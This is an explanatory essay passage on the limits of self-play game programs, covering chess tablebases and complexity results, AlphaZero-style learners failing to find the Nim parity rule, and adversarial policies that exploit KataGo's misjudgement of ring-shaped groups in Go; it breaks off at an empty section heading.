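Chess also has endgame databases, called tablebases, which Stockfish could consult in its second match with AlphaZero. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that a tablebase's moves are guaranteed to be right, while an engine's usually are not. The first tables for seven pieces took up over 100 terabytes and were not free to use. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, later announced the first free set, made by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man.

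Plaat notes that the correct line in an endgame sometimes looks artificial and counterintuitive. One of the most famous endings in chess comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. According to Lichess's *Op1*, it took about 30 years to establish that Black had only one move to draw, a bishop retreat into the corner.

That ending has eight pieces, and the tables for eight are far from complete. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, about 90 times as many. Lichess now offers a partial set, computed by Marc Bourzutschky, that covers only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, so the program needs far fewer other tables. The partial set takes up 63 tebibytes and includes 1.3% of all eight-piece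 positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings in real games are of this kind.

A pawn that reaches the far side of the board nearly always becomes a queen, but in rare positions the best result requires a knight, bishop or rook instead. A program that ignored those positions would need eight other eight-piece tables to handle the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. A program that gets every position in that ending right needs 175.

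De Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated in 2026 that the complete set of eight-piece tables would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and he thinks the main obstacle is finding someone to store it. His program can compute the tables on a good home computer, taking roughly two weeks for each of the largest ones without pawns and perhaps a month for those with one pawn. There are 2,520 tables, and he doesn't expect the full set before the end of 2030.

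The seven-piece tables contain fewer than one in 10^25 of all chess positions. Chess could be solved from the starting position without searching all the rest. In both checkers and Othello, the number of positions searched was close to the total raised to the power of two thirds. Two games are not enough to establish a pattern, but if chess followed the same one, solving it would require searching about 5 × 10^26 positions, even on the lowest estimate of the total. At the speed of the Stockfish that played AlphaZero in 2018, that would take over 200 billion years.

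### Boards of any size

Perhaps somebody will find a clever shortcut for chess on the ordinary board, and no theorem rules this out. The eight-by-eight board has a finite number of positions, so a big enough table would contain every answer. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, so applying it requires chess on boards of any size.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*, studied such a version, in which each side has one king and the numbers of other pieces grow with the board. They proved that deciding who can force checkmate from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem in exponential time. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so an *n*-by-*n* board has at most 13^(*n*²) arrangements, and a program can work back through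 all of them from the checkmates. It also means that every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated quickly into a chess position, and knowing who can force mate from that position answers the original problem.

It follows that no fast method exists, because some problems in this class provably need more than polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of the input's length). Let *D* be a program that takes the text of another program *P*, runs *P* on *P*'s own text for an exponential number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Suppose a program *Q* always gave the same answers as *D* in polynomial time. Given the text of *Q*, padded if necessary, *D* would have time to run *Q* to the end and give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. A fast solver for *n*-by-*n* chess would yield a fast substitute for *D*, so it can't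 exist either.

The difficulty of computing good play in chess depends on the rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A similar limit on larger boards would keep games short enough to put the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) cites James Storer's related result that deciding whether a player can force mate within a polynomial number of moves is among the hardest problems in that class.

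J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. His proof depends on ko, a situation in which the players could recapture the same stone for ever if the rules didn't forbid it. Countries differ in exactly what they forbid, and *Go Complexities* warns that people often quote Robson's result without mentioning the rules. Tromp wrote in *Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson* (2018) that it was an open problem whether Go under Chinese rules is any harder than PSPACE. Shogi is also EXPTIME-complete, while Hex and Othello, in which every move fills a space, are only PSPACE-complete.

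In October 2026 a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It held that every method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method that needs fewer. The blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), lists some results that had depended on the hypothesis, such as lower bounds on the time needed to find a group of points in a network that are all connected to each other.

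The argument with *D* proves the bound for chess without using 3-SAT or any unproved assumption. The difficulty of Hex and Othello is less certain, because nobody has proved that PSPACE contains any problem that needs more than polynomial time. A fast method for them therefore remains possible in principle.

We can infer little from results of this kind about inputs of practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's method with the best time bound tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Similarly, the chess theorem doesn't establish that ordinary games are hard to compute, because it concerns the worst positions on enormous boards, and the positions in its proof look nothing like those in ordinary games. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), who had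 proved an earlier hardness result for Go, acknowledged that it might have no bearing on play from an empty board.

Even so, the theorem settles a point of principle in the dispute about axioms. The rules of *n*-by-*n* chess fit on a page for any *n* and imply an answer for every position, but no single procedure can find all the answers in polynomial time. A deterministic program that both trained and played in polynomial time would have to misjudge some positions on large boards. Whether an exponentially long training run could produce a small network that is always right is an open and surprisingly hard problem.

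### Superhuman but not perfect

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes a superhuman player, which does better than people or strong programs, from a perfect one, which chooses an optimal move in every legal position. In chess, tablebases make it possible to test for perfection, at least in endings.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the natural program to test is its open-source relative, Leela Chess Zero. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela matched AlphaZero's performance against Stockfish 8 on comparable hardware.

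Leela can miss a forced win. *Chess AI* (2021) gave it a famous puzzle in which the solution begins with a knight check and ends, many moves later, in mate. Leela examined 60 million positions and didn't find it. Its network had given the check a probability of 7.4% and a tempting capture by the same knight 15.8%. The search then made this preference much stronger, and 92.5% of the positions it examined followed from the capture. Leela is efficient because it samples the promising moves, and *Chess AI* notes that it can find the best line after looking at far fewer positions than Stockfish. But this sampling also makes Leela miss the right move when that move looks bad for long enough. Because the puzzle was composed to be difficult, it can't show how often this happens in games.

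In a test reported in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Stockfish played 50,000 fast games against a copy of itself that could consult the six-piece tablebases. The copy came out ahead by 1.3 Elo points, with a margin of error of 1.5, so perfect knowledge of hundreds of endings made no measurable difference to the engine's strength. Stockfish may still misplay these endings, because a mistake affects the score only when it changes the result, and many games may be decided before so few pieces are left.

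### Training in place of search

A player can do its computing during the game or beforehand, and AlphaGo Zero shows how much each contributes. In DeepMind's tournament, the full program had a rating of 5,185, while its network alone, playing the move it rated highest with no look-ahead, had a rating of 3,055. On the Elo scale, that gap means the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Yet the network was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search. The computing done in training was enough for the network to play at about a professional level without look-ahead.

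In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones measured how playing strength in Hex depends on computation by training many versions of AlphaZero with different amounts of computation on boards of different sizes. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games, which means odds of two to one, or a difference of 120 Elo points. If the same ratio holds at every step, ten doublings give odds of about a thousand to one for roughly a thousand times the computation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds that the slope was the same for every board size and that Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar laws for Connect Four and Pentago.

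Jones also found that a player with ten times more training needed about 15 times less search to be equally strong. At that rate, 100 times the training could reduce a search of around 225 evaluations to one. Search can't be reduced further, since a player has to evaluate the position at least once.

Jones was surprised that such a simple trade was possible, because search during play had seemed to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions it might meet. This also suggests that training is worthwhile for a program that will play many games, because it takes a lot of compute once and then benefits every game.

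Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess program that does all its search before play, when its training data is prepared. They had Stockfish 16 score the legal moves in positions from ten million human games, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The network scores each legal move and plays the best, without looking at any replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

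This network learned from about 15 billion moves, each scored by a Stockfish search, and not from self-play, so it is no evidence that the rules alone are enough. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) therefore describes it as distilling a search into a network. The network copies the search imperfectly, and Stockfish remains much stronger.

How much training this takes depends on the design of the network. Monroe and the Leela team matched its strength with about a thirtieth of the computation by using a better representation of the board. Their largest network can also recognize a fortress, a position in which the stronger side cannot break through the weaker side's defense. Search is poor at this because, even dozens of moves ahead, the stronger side can still have extra pieces and no apparent risk of losing. In one example, the network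 found the only drawing move and correctly judged the position a draw.

### Stockfish and Leela since AlphaZero

Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and in the spring of 2020. Stockfish then won every season through 2024, usually against Leela in the final. Stockfish won partly by adopting what Leela and AlphaZero had shown to work.

Since 2020 Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network of a type called NNUE, which Yu Nasu had designed for shogi programs. The name refers to how cheaply the program can update it. For each piece on each square, the network has a list of learned weights, **w**. Its first layer simply adds up the lists for the pieces on the board. When a piece moves from square *A* to square *B*, almost nothing in the sum changes, so the program computes the new first layer **h**′ from the old one:

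**h**′ = **h** − **w**(piece, *A*) + **w**(piece, *B*)

The weights also depend on the king's square, so a king move requires a fresh sum, but most moves need only a few additions and subtractions. The remaining layers are tiny. An ordinary processor can therefore evaluate positions fast enough for Stockfish to keep its alpha-beta search, which examines far more positions than Leela's search does.

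Stockfish's network is trained on positions already scored by search. Since 2021 much of this data has come from Leela, so Stockfish's evaluation now derives partly from self-play. By early 2024 its developers had completely removed the hand-made formula for evaluating positions. With the same rules and essentially the same search, Stockfish played better using a learned evaluation than using a formula people had refined for decades.

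### Certainty and skill

Playing well takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to prove that one has played well. At 60,000 positions a second, AlphaZero could examine about 650 million positions in the three hours it had for a game against Stockfish, while chess has at least 10^40. Its training was also modest by this measure. If a self-play game lasted around 100 turns, 44 million games with 800 simulations per turn come to about 3.5 trillion simulations. In solving checkers, a far smaller game, the forward search alone took nearly 30 times as many steps. Each of AlphaZero's steps took much more computation because it involved running a large network, but the network judged positions better, so AlphaZero could play well while examining fewer of them.

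The computation needed for search limits these programs, but it doesn't stop them at the human level. Jones didn't know beforehand whether strength in Hex would jump at some amount of computation, but he found that it rose smoothly. Each further gain of 120 points takes as much computation as all the previous gains combined. A program can therefore keep improving as long as its computation keeps doubling, though it may still end up well short of perfect play. Nobody knows how far short today's best chess and Go programs are.

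A game's size is a poor guide to where this will happen. Nim, a game played with piles of counters, can have more possible moves than chess and still has a very easy winning strategy. Fraenkel (2006) uses this example to answer the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. He thinks chess is unlikely to have an easy winning strategy, partly because of the EXPTIME result. Anyone who knows the strategy for Nim can compute perfect play with very little work, so if a self-play program fails at Nim, the difficulty of the computation can't be the reason.

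## Nim: a simple rule that self-play does not find

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from a row of heaps. On each turn, a player chooses one heap and takes one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter on the board wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901.

Bouton's method is to write the size of each heap in binary and look at the columns. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

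| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 1 under each column with an odd number of 1s. This row is the nim-sum, the result of adding the heaps in binary without carrying, which is 2 here. The player to move can force a win unless the nim-sum is 0, and the winning moves are those that make it 0. Only the twos column is odd here, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column, so the only winning move is to reduce the 3 (011) to 1 (001).

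Every move changes at least one binary digit of exactly one heap, so a player who faces a nim-sum of 0 must leave a nonzero one. A player who faces a nonzero nim-sum can return it to 0 by finding the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s, picking a heap with a 1 there, and flipping that heap's digit in every such column. This move is legal because the leftmost digit it changes goes from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller. The same player can do this on every turn until the board is empty.

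So the full solution follows from the rules, and anyone can apply it by hand, even to a hundred heaps. Mossakowski (2017), in *AI Challenge*, quotes Joe Shipman, who suggested on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics that Nim would be "a superb test case" for programs that learn by self-play, since correct play depends on the whole position and any small change to the position can alter the correct move.

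Nim also stands for a larger family. In an impartial game, both players always have the same moves available. If the player who cannot move loses, every position in a finite game of this kind behaves like a single Nim heap of some size, and when the game splits into independent parts, the nim-sum of their sizes decides who wins. (Working out those sizes can be very hard in other games.)

### An AlphaZero-style program learns Nim

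For *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis built a program with the same self-play loop as AlphaZero. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger ones added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. They encoded the board as a row of symbols, with 1 for each counter, 0 for each counter already removed and −1 between heaps. The network was an LSTM, which processes its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, so in principle it is suited to tracking whether a count is odd or even.

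They then checked the network against the nim-sum. The last column shows how often it correctly classified a position as won or lost. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Value network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

The policy network also did worse with more heaps. With five heaps, its top-ranked move was a winning one much more often than a random move would be, but with seven heaps it was hardly better than chance.

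Two positions show how this affects the search. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of 9. But from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move cuts the 9 to 2, it gave 97.4% to cutting the 9 to 1. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move about nine times. The value network correctly rated the cut to 1 as losing, which should have steered the search toward other moves. But it presumably misjudged the position after the winning move, because otherwise those few visits would have led the search to try that move more often.

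At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy gave all the moves nearly equal probabilities and the values were all close to zero. Four million simulations left two of the three winning moves with about 1% of the visits each. (The paper misidentifies the third, which takes three counters from the heap of 9, not seven.)

These experiments are small by DeepMind's standards. Zhou and Riis describe about 500 rounds of training on 100 games each, which would make some 50,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. With much more training, a program could probably master seven heaps by memorizing every position. But 50 heaps in the same pattern have about 3 × 10^79 positions, so a program would have to learn the rule instead. Zhou and Riis say they aim to diagnose the difficulty, and they don't claim to prove that no program of this type can learn Nim.

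### Champions and experts

The seven-heap program's rating against its earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off, even though its network could barely distinguish winning positions from losing ones. A rating of this kind only compares a program with its earlier versions, which may evaluate positions just as poorly.

*Impartial Games* therefore distinguishes two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert finds the best move in every position that can arise in legal play. A champion may be able to steer every game into positions it knows, so that it never needs to know how to play the others.

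The paper's most extreme example is a board with one heap of 2 and a large number of heaps of 1, say a hundred. The first player wins by taking the heap of 2. Every later move removes a single counter, so no later choice affects the result, and a program that remembers only the first move is a champion. An expert must also know the winning move when any number of the heaps of 1 are already gone, which is to take both counters from the heap of 2 if the number of heaps of 1 left is even, and only one if it is odd.

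AlphaZero was built and tested to beat opponents, and strong Go programs have turned out to have exploitable gaps. Riis says that self-play on Nim can lead to a program "becoming competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions". The quote is from *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the paper's publication in the journal *Machine Learning*.

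### Why parity is hard to learn

The parity of a set of binary digits is whether it has an odd or an even number of 1s, so a nim-sum consists of the parity of each column. Seeing only some of the digits doesn't help a learner guess their parity. If you cover one heap in a Nim position, only one size for that heap would make the position lost, such as 7 when the visible heaps are 3 and 4. Unless you know something about the hidden heap, the visible ones don't help you guess who is winning. If you cover a corner of a chessboard, you can still make a good guess by counting the pieces you can see.

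Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A chess network can begin with a crude rule about material and refine it. With random binary digits, knowing some but not all of them predicts their parity no better than a coin toss, so a network learning parity has no crude rule to refine.

*Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) summarizes a 2017 theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah about learning parity with gradient-based methods. There are 2^*n* parity functions on *n* digits, one for each subset of digits that might count. On random strings, the variance of the gradient across these functions is at most a constant divided by 2^*n*. With 30 digits, the gradient is therefore almost the same whichever function the network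 is supposed to learn, and in the 2017 experiments a network did no better than guessing at that length.

The choice of examples makes a big difference, though. An LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of 50 digits, but succeeded when the strings had random lengths between 1 and 50, apparently because it could learn from the short ones first. Self-play in Nim might also provide easy examples, since every game eventually reaches positions with only a few counters.

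But self-play also provides wrong answers, because the labels come from the results of games, and early in training the winner is close to random. In chess a slightly inferior move often leaves the result unchanged, whereas in Nim every wrong move from a won position loses. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, gives an idealized formula for the damage. If players err on a fraction *ε* of their moves and each error reverses the result, then a game of *L* moves ends with the right winner with probability

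½ + ½(1 − 2*ε*)^*L*

Random games with seven heaps last about 16 moves. In games of that length, players who got nine moves out of ten right would produce the correct label only 51.4% of the time.

Zhou and Riis measured how many wrong labels a network could tolerate while learning parity. They trained an LSTM on a mixture of easy and hard strings, mislabelling some of them and reducing the share of wrong labels to zero as the network improved. With strings of 20 digits, it still learned parity when 45% of the labels were wrong at the start. With 100 digits, anything above about 5% could prevent it from learning. The simulated errors were random, and those in real self-play may follow patterns that do more or less harm.

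### Is the network or the self-play at fault?

*Impartial Games* reports two experiments with five heaps, meant to separate the problem of bad labels, which lies with self-play, from the lack of partial credit, which is a problem for the network.

In the first experiment, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with two lookup tables, one for the policy and one for the value, and changed nothing else. A table stores each position separately, so it can represent parity but learns nothing about positions it hasn't visited. The tables chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's, which suggests that self-play was producing usable training data that the network failed to learn from. But the tables were no better than the network at judging who was winning, so the experiment supports the paper's diagnosis for the policy but not for the value.

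The second experiment kept the network and changed the game. Each player now owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The best plan is to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves, and the program learned this within ten rounds of training. This makes it unlikely that a bug or the way the board was encoded caused the failure at ordinary Nim. The result is weaker evidence about parity, because the new game is easier in every way. Taking one counter is right in every position, so the network doesn't have to judge the position.

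Riis ran a cleaner test without self-play. He gave a network a million positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, already written in binary and labelled with every winning move. After 200 passes through the data, it chose a winning move in about 8% of new positions, close to what random legal moves would achieve. The fault must lie with the network and its training method, since neither wrong labels nor a shortage of search can explain this result.

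Self-play seems to be more of the problem in Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns removing a square from a rectangular bar, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* reports that on a 10-by-11 bar, an AlphaZero-style program found a winning move 47% of the time when one existed. When the researchers added a perfect solver's moves to the training targets, the same kind of network made no mistakes in 60 games from the starting position. It was still only a champion, since it was right in 83% of positions reached by random moves, but this kind of network could evidently learn far more about Chomp than it had from self-play alone.

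### Other inputs and other designs

In Riis's test, binary digits were not enough to make Nim easy for the network, but adding the previous position to the input made it right more than 99.9% of the time. The previous position helps because the player can copy the opponent's change instead of adding up the columns of binary digits. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, with a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. That changes only the last binary digit, so the player can restore the nim-sum to 0 by changing the last digit of another heap, for example by reducing the 3 to 2. This works only for a player who is already winning, because the training data always began from a nim-sum of 0. In Chomp, adding recent positions gave no improvement.

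A different architecture could help too. Riis proves that a network of fixed depth and reasonable size, whose weights and thresholds stay within a fixed range, must misplay some Nim positions once there are enough heaps. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose weights can grow with the input, and a recurrent network can compute parity by storing a single digit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. But the LSTM in *Impartial Games* was recurrent and still didn't find the rule, so a network that can represent a solution won't necessarily learn it.

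Look-ahead can also do the counting. If both players always take one counter, the first player wins exactly when the total is odd, so the result gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Riis trained a network to imitate four simple ways of playing like this one, and the results of all four together correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost.

*Impartial Games* proposes going further, by combining a network with a part that reasons in symbols, or by letting a program do a separate calculation before it moves. Neither idea has been tested in experiments yet. In the experiments that succeeded at Nim, someone who knew the solution had chosen the training examples or the ways of playing. Riis says that whether self-play could discover such examples or ways of playing remains an open problem.

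### Inductive bias and search cost

The difficulty of computing good play explains little of the program's failure at Nim. An ordinary computer can solve every position of the seven-heap game in seconds by working backwards from the empty board. This takes fewer than 32 million steps, one for each legal move in each position. The program ran four million simulations on a single position and still didn't settle on a winning move.

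If training counts as a search through the possible settings of the network's parameters, you could still say that the computation needed for search is the only limit, but the amount needed then depends on the learner as well as on the rules. For this network, the settings that compute nim-sums are extremely hard to find. A learner that tried short computer programs in order of length would probably find the nim-sum early, because ordinary processors can add two numbers without carrying in a single instruction, but it would probably make no progress at chess. A neural network has the opposite inductive bias. It is good at combining many small clues into a judgment, which a player needs to do to assess king safety, but this doesn't help with Nim because the game has no such clues.

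Self-play's failure to find the rule for Nim supports the expectation that a closed system may stall early, but not the stronger claim that the axioms set the limit. The rules of Nim imply the whole solution, and Bouton deduced it from them. With a learner this badly matched to the game, more self-play may only produce more positions to memorize.

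## KataGo: superhuman Go with exploitable errors

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human player. In 2022, researchers trained a program that beat it in nearly every game, using a trick that a person can learn. KataGo had this simple gap in its play even though neural networks are much better suited to Go than to Nim.

### How KataGo differs from AlphaZero

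Wu (2019) aimed to reduce the computation needed for AlphaZero's method in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. The resulting program, KataGo, started from random moves and used no human games. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics cards, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had needed about 50 times as much computation.

Some of KataGo's efficiency improvements would work in any game, but others are specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero's input showed only the current and recent positions and whose turn it was. KataGo's input also marks groups with one, two or three liberties. (A liberty is an empty point next to a group of connected stones, and a player captures a group by filling its last one.) Other inputs mark stones that a ladder would capture and areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again.

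Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board when the game ends, in addition to the best moves and the winner. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the ownership of the points shows which part of the board caused the loss, which the result alone doesn't.

In test runs without the score and ownership targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small adjustments to how it passes, it needed about 1.55 times as much. The rules determine all of these quantities, but someone who knew Go decided they were worth computing. KataGo is therefore a less pure case than AlphaZero of learning from the rules alone.

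### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary used the same kind of training as AlphaZero, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search came to KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to choose the reply. The adversary started with random parameters and played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest one, as that version was given more and more search.

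The first adversary won through a technicality of scoring, by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which found a real weakness. Its training took 14% of the computation that KataGo's had. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the hand-written rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
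|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it runs more than 128 simulations per move. Ten million simulations take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and finished with a beginner's rank of around 17 kyu. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and nearly any amateur beats the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they put all players on a single scale, on which a player who tends to beat one opponent should also tend to beat anyone weaker than that opponent.

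Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest on the server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable.

Other Go programs have the same weakness, so KataGo's Go-specific additions do not explain it. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, an open reproduction of AlphaGo Zero's method, and other people have beaten ELF OpenGo and several more programs in the same way. Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained a similar adversary against an exact copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move, though AlphaZero may be slightly weaker than the best humans at that setting.

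### The error about rings

The adversary's trick is to get KataGo to build a group of stones that loops round and joins up with itself. In this small example, X is KataGo, O is the adversary, and *a* and *b* are empty points:

```
.  O  O  a  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  b  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  O  .
```

KataGo's 16 stones form a square ring around eight of the adversary's stones, with more of the adversary's stones outside. The ring has one liberty, at *a*. If the adversary moves next, it plays at *a* and captures all 16 stones. If KataGo moves next, it can save the ring by playing at *b*, which captures the eight stones inside. A beginner can work this out by counting liberties.

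In real games the rings are larger and the danger develops slowly. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary started a small group at move 20 that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it, and from move 74 the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding KataGo's stones. KataGo could have saved the ring with an easy move at any time until move 189. In such games KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

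Wu has suggested that the network misjudges rings because it counts the same liberties more than once. To judge whether a large group is safe, the network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. On a ring, this information may come back to where it started and be counted again, which would make the ring look much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two. One position in each pair has a complete ring and the other a broken one. The difference has almost no effect on the score or the best move, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. This shows that the ring shape matters, but not that double counting is the reason.

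More search prevents some of KataGo's errors, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set traps whose last chance of escape came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five games that KataGo lost while using a million simulations per move, it didn't find the saving move even with a billion.

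### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start about one in 1,250 of its self-play games from positions with rings, after spending hours preparing examples by hand. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 400 test games against a May 2023 KataGo network using search. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

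In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other, and trained it from scratch by self-play. For each defence, they then trained an adversary against the finished program.

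| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries attacked rings. Their win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations without attacking a ring. It got KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, in a place where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

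The defences made KataGo harder to attack. After the nine rounds, a new adversary trained with under 5% of KataGo's computation won 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. However, the adversaries kept finding rings of slightly different shapes, with different stones inside, that worked. People find these variations about equally easy to handle.

The transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, the researchers also say that larger pattern detectors didn't help, but they trained those networks on old KataGo games, which may have passed on the error.

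A network that mixes transformer and convolutional layers looks more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) put transformer layers between convolutional ones in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In games that started from positions where a ring had already begun to form, the original adversary beat the mixed network 24% of the time and an ordinary convolutional network 70% of the time. However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's added positions had also looked like a success until someone trained a new adversary against KataGo.

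The May 2024 network seems to be the latest version of KataGo that anyone has publicly tested against an adversary trained to beat it, so how the current version would do is unknown. Researchers still rely on KataGo to judge ordinary positions. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a game.

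### Why self-play misses these positions

A self-play program trains on the positions that its own games reach. Let *d*(*s*) be the share of training positions that are *s*, and let *z̄*(*s*) be the average result of self-play games that pass through *s*. With AlphaZero's squared error, training the value network amounts to reducing

Σ *d*(*s*) · (*v*(*s*) − *z̄*(*s*))²

If a kind of position almost never comes up, *d*(*s*) is close to zero, so misjudging it adds almost nothing to the network's average error. Large rings are rare in normal play.

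The average result *z̄*(*s*) can also be wrong. The same network plays both sides in self-play, so if a doomed ring appears and the network overrates it for one side, it also overrates it for the other. The opponent then plays elsewhere instead of attacking the ring. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the result trains the network to rate the ring as safe.

Random exploration is unlikely to break this pattern. It can make a program try one odd move, but the attack takes dozens of moves that look pointless until the capture. KataGo missed the rings even though Wu had built much more variety into its training games than AlphaZero's had. Some games started with extra stones for Black or with strange openings, and others branched off to try a move the search would not have chosen.

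Others have changed where self-play games begin. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* cites a finding by Trudeau and Bowling that starting every game from the opening position can leave a program poorly trained on important later positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit, a method that starts many games from positions stored during earlier games or searches. This should give a program more practice in positions it seldom reaches. But the stored positions come from the program's own play and search, so a program that never considers attacking a ring may store few positions that would correct its error.

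Self-play may not be the whole explanation. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested was trained on a million games between strong human players, and it also misjudged rings. Human games probably contain very few large rings, so training on them, like self-play, provides few examples. But people can count the liberties of such a ring even if they have never seen one.

### A limit of learned play or an ordinary gap?

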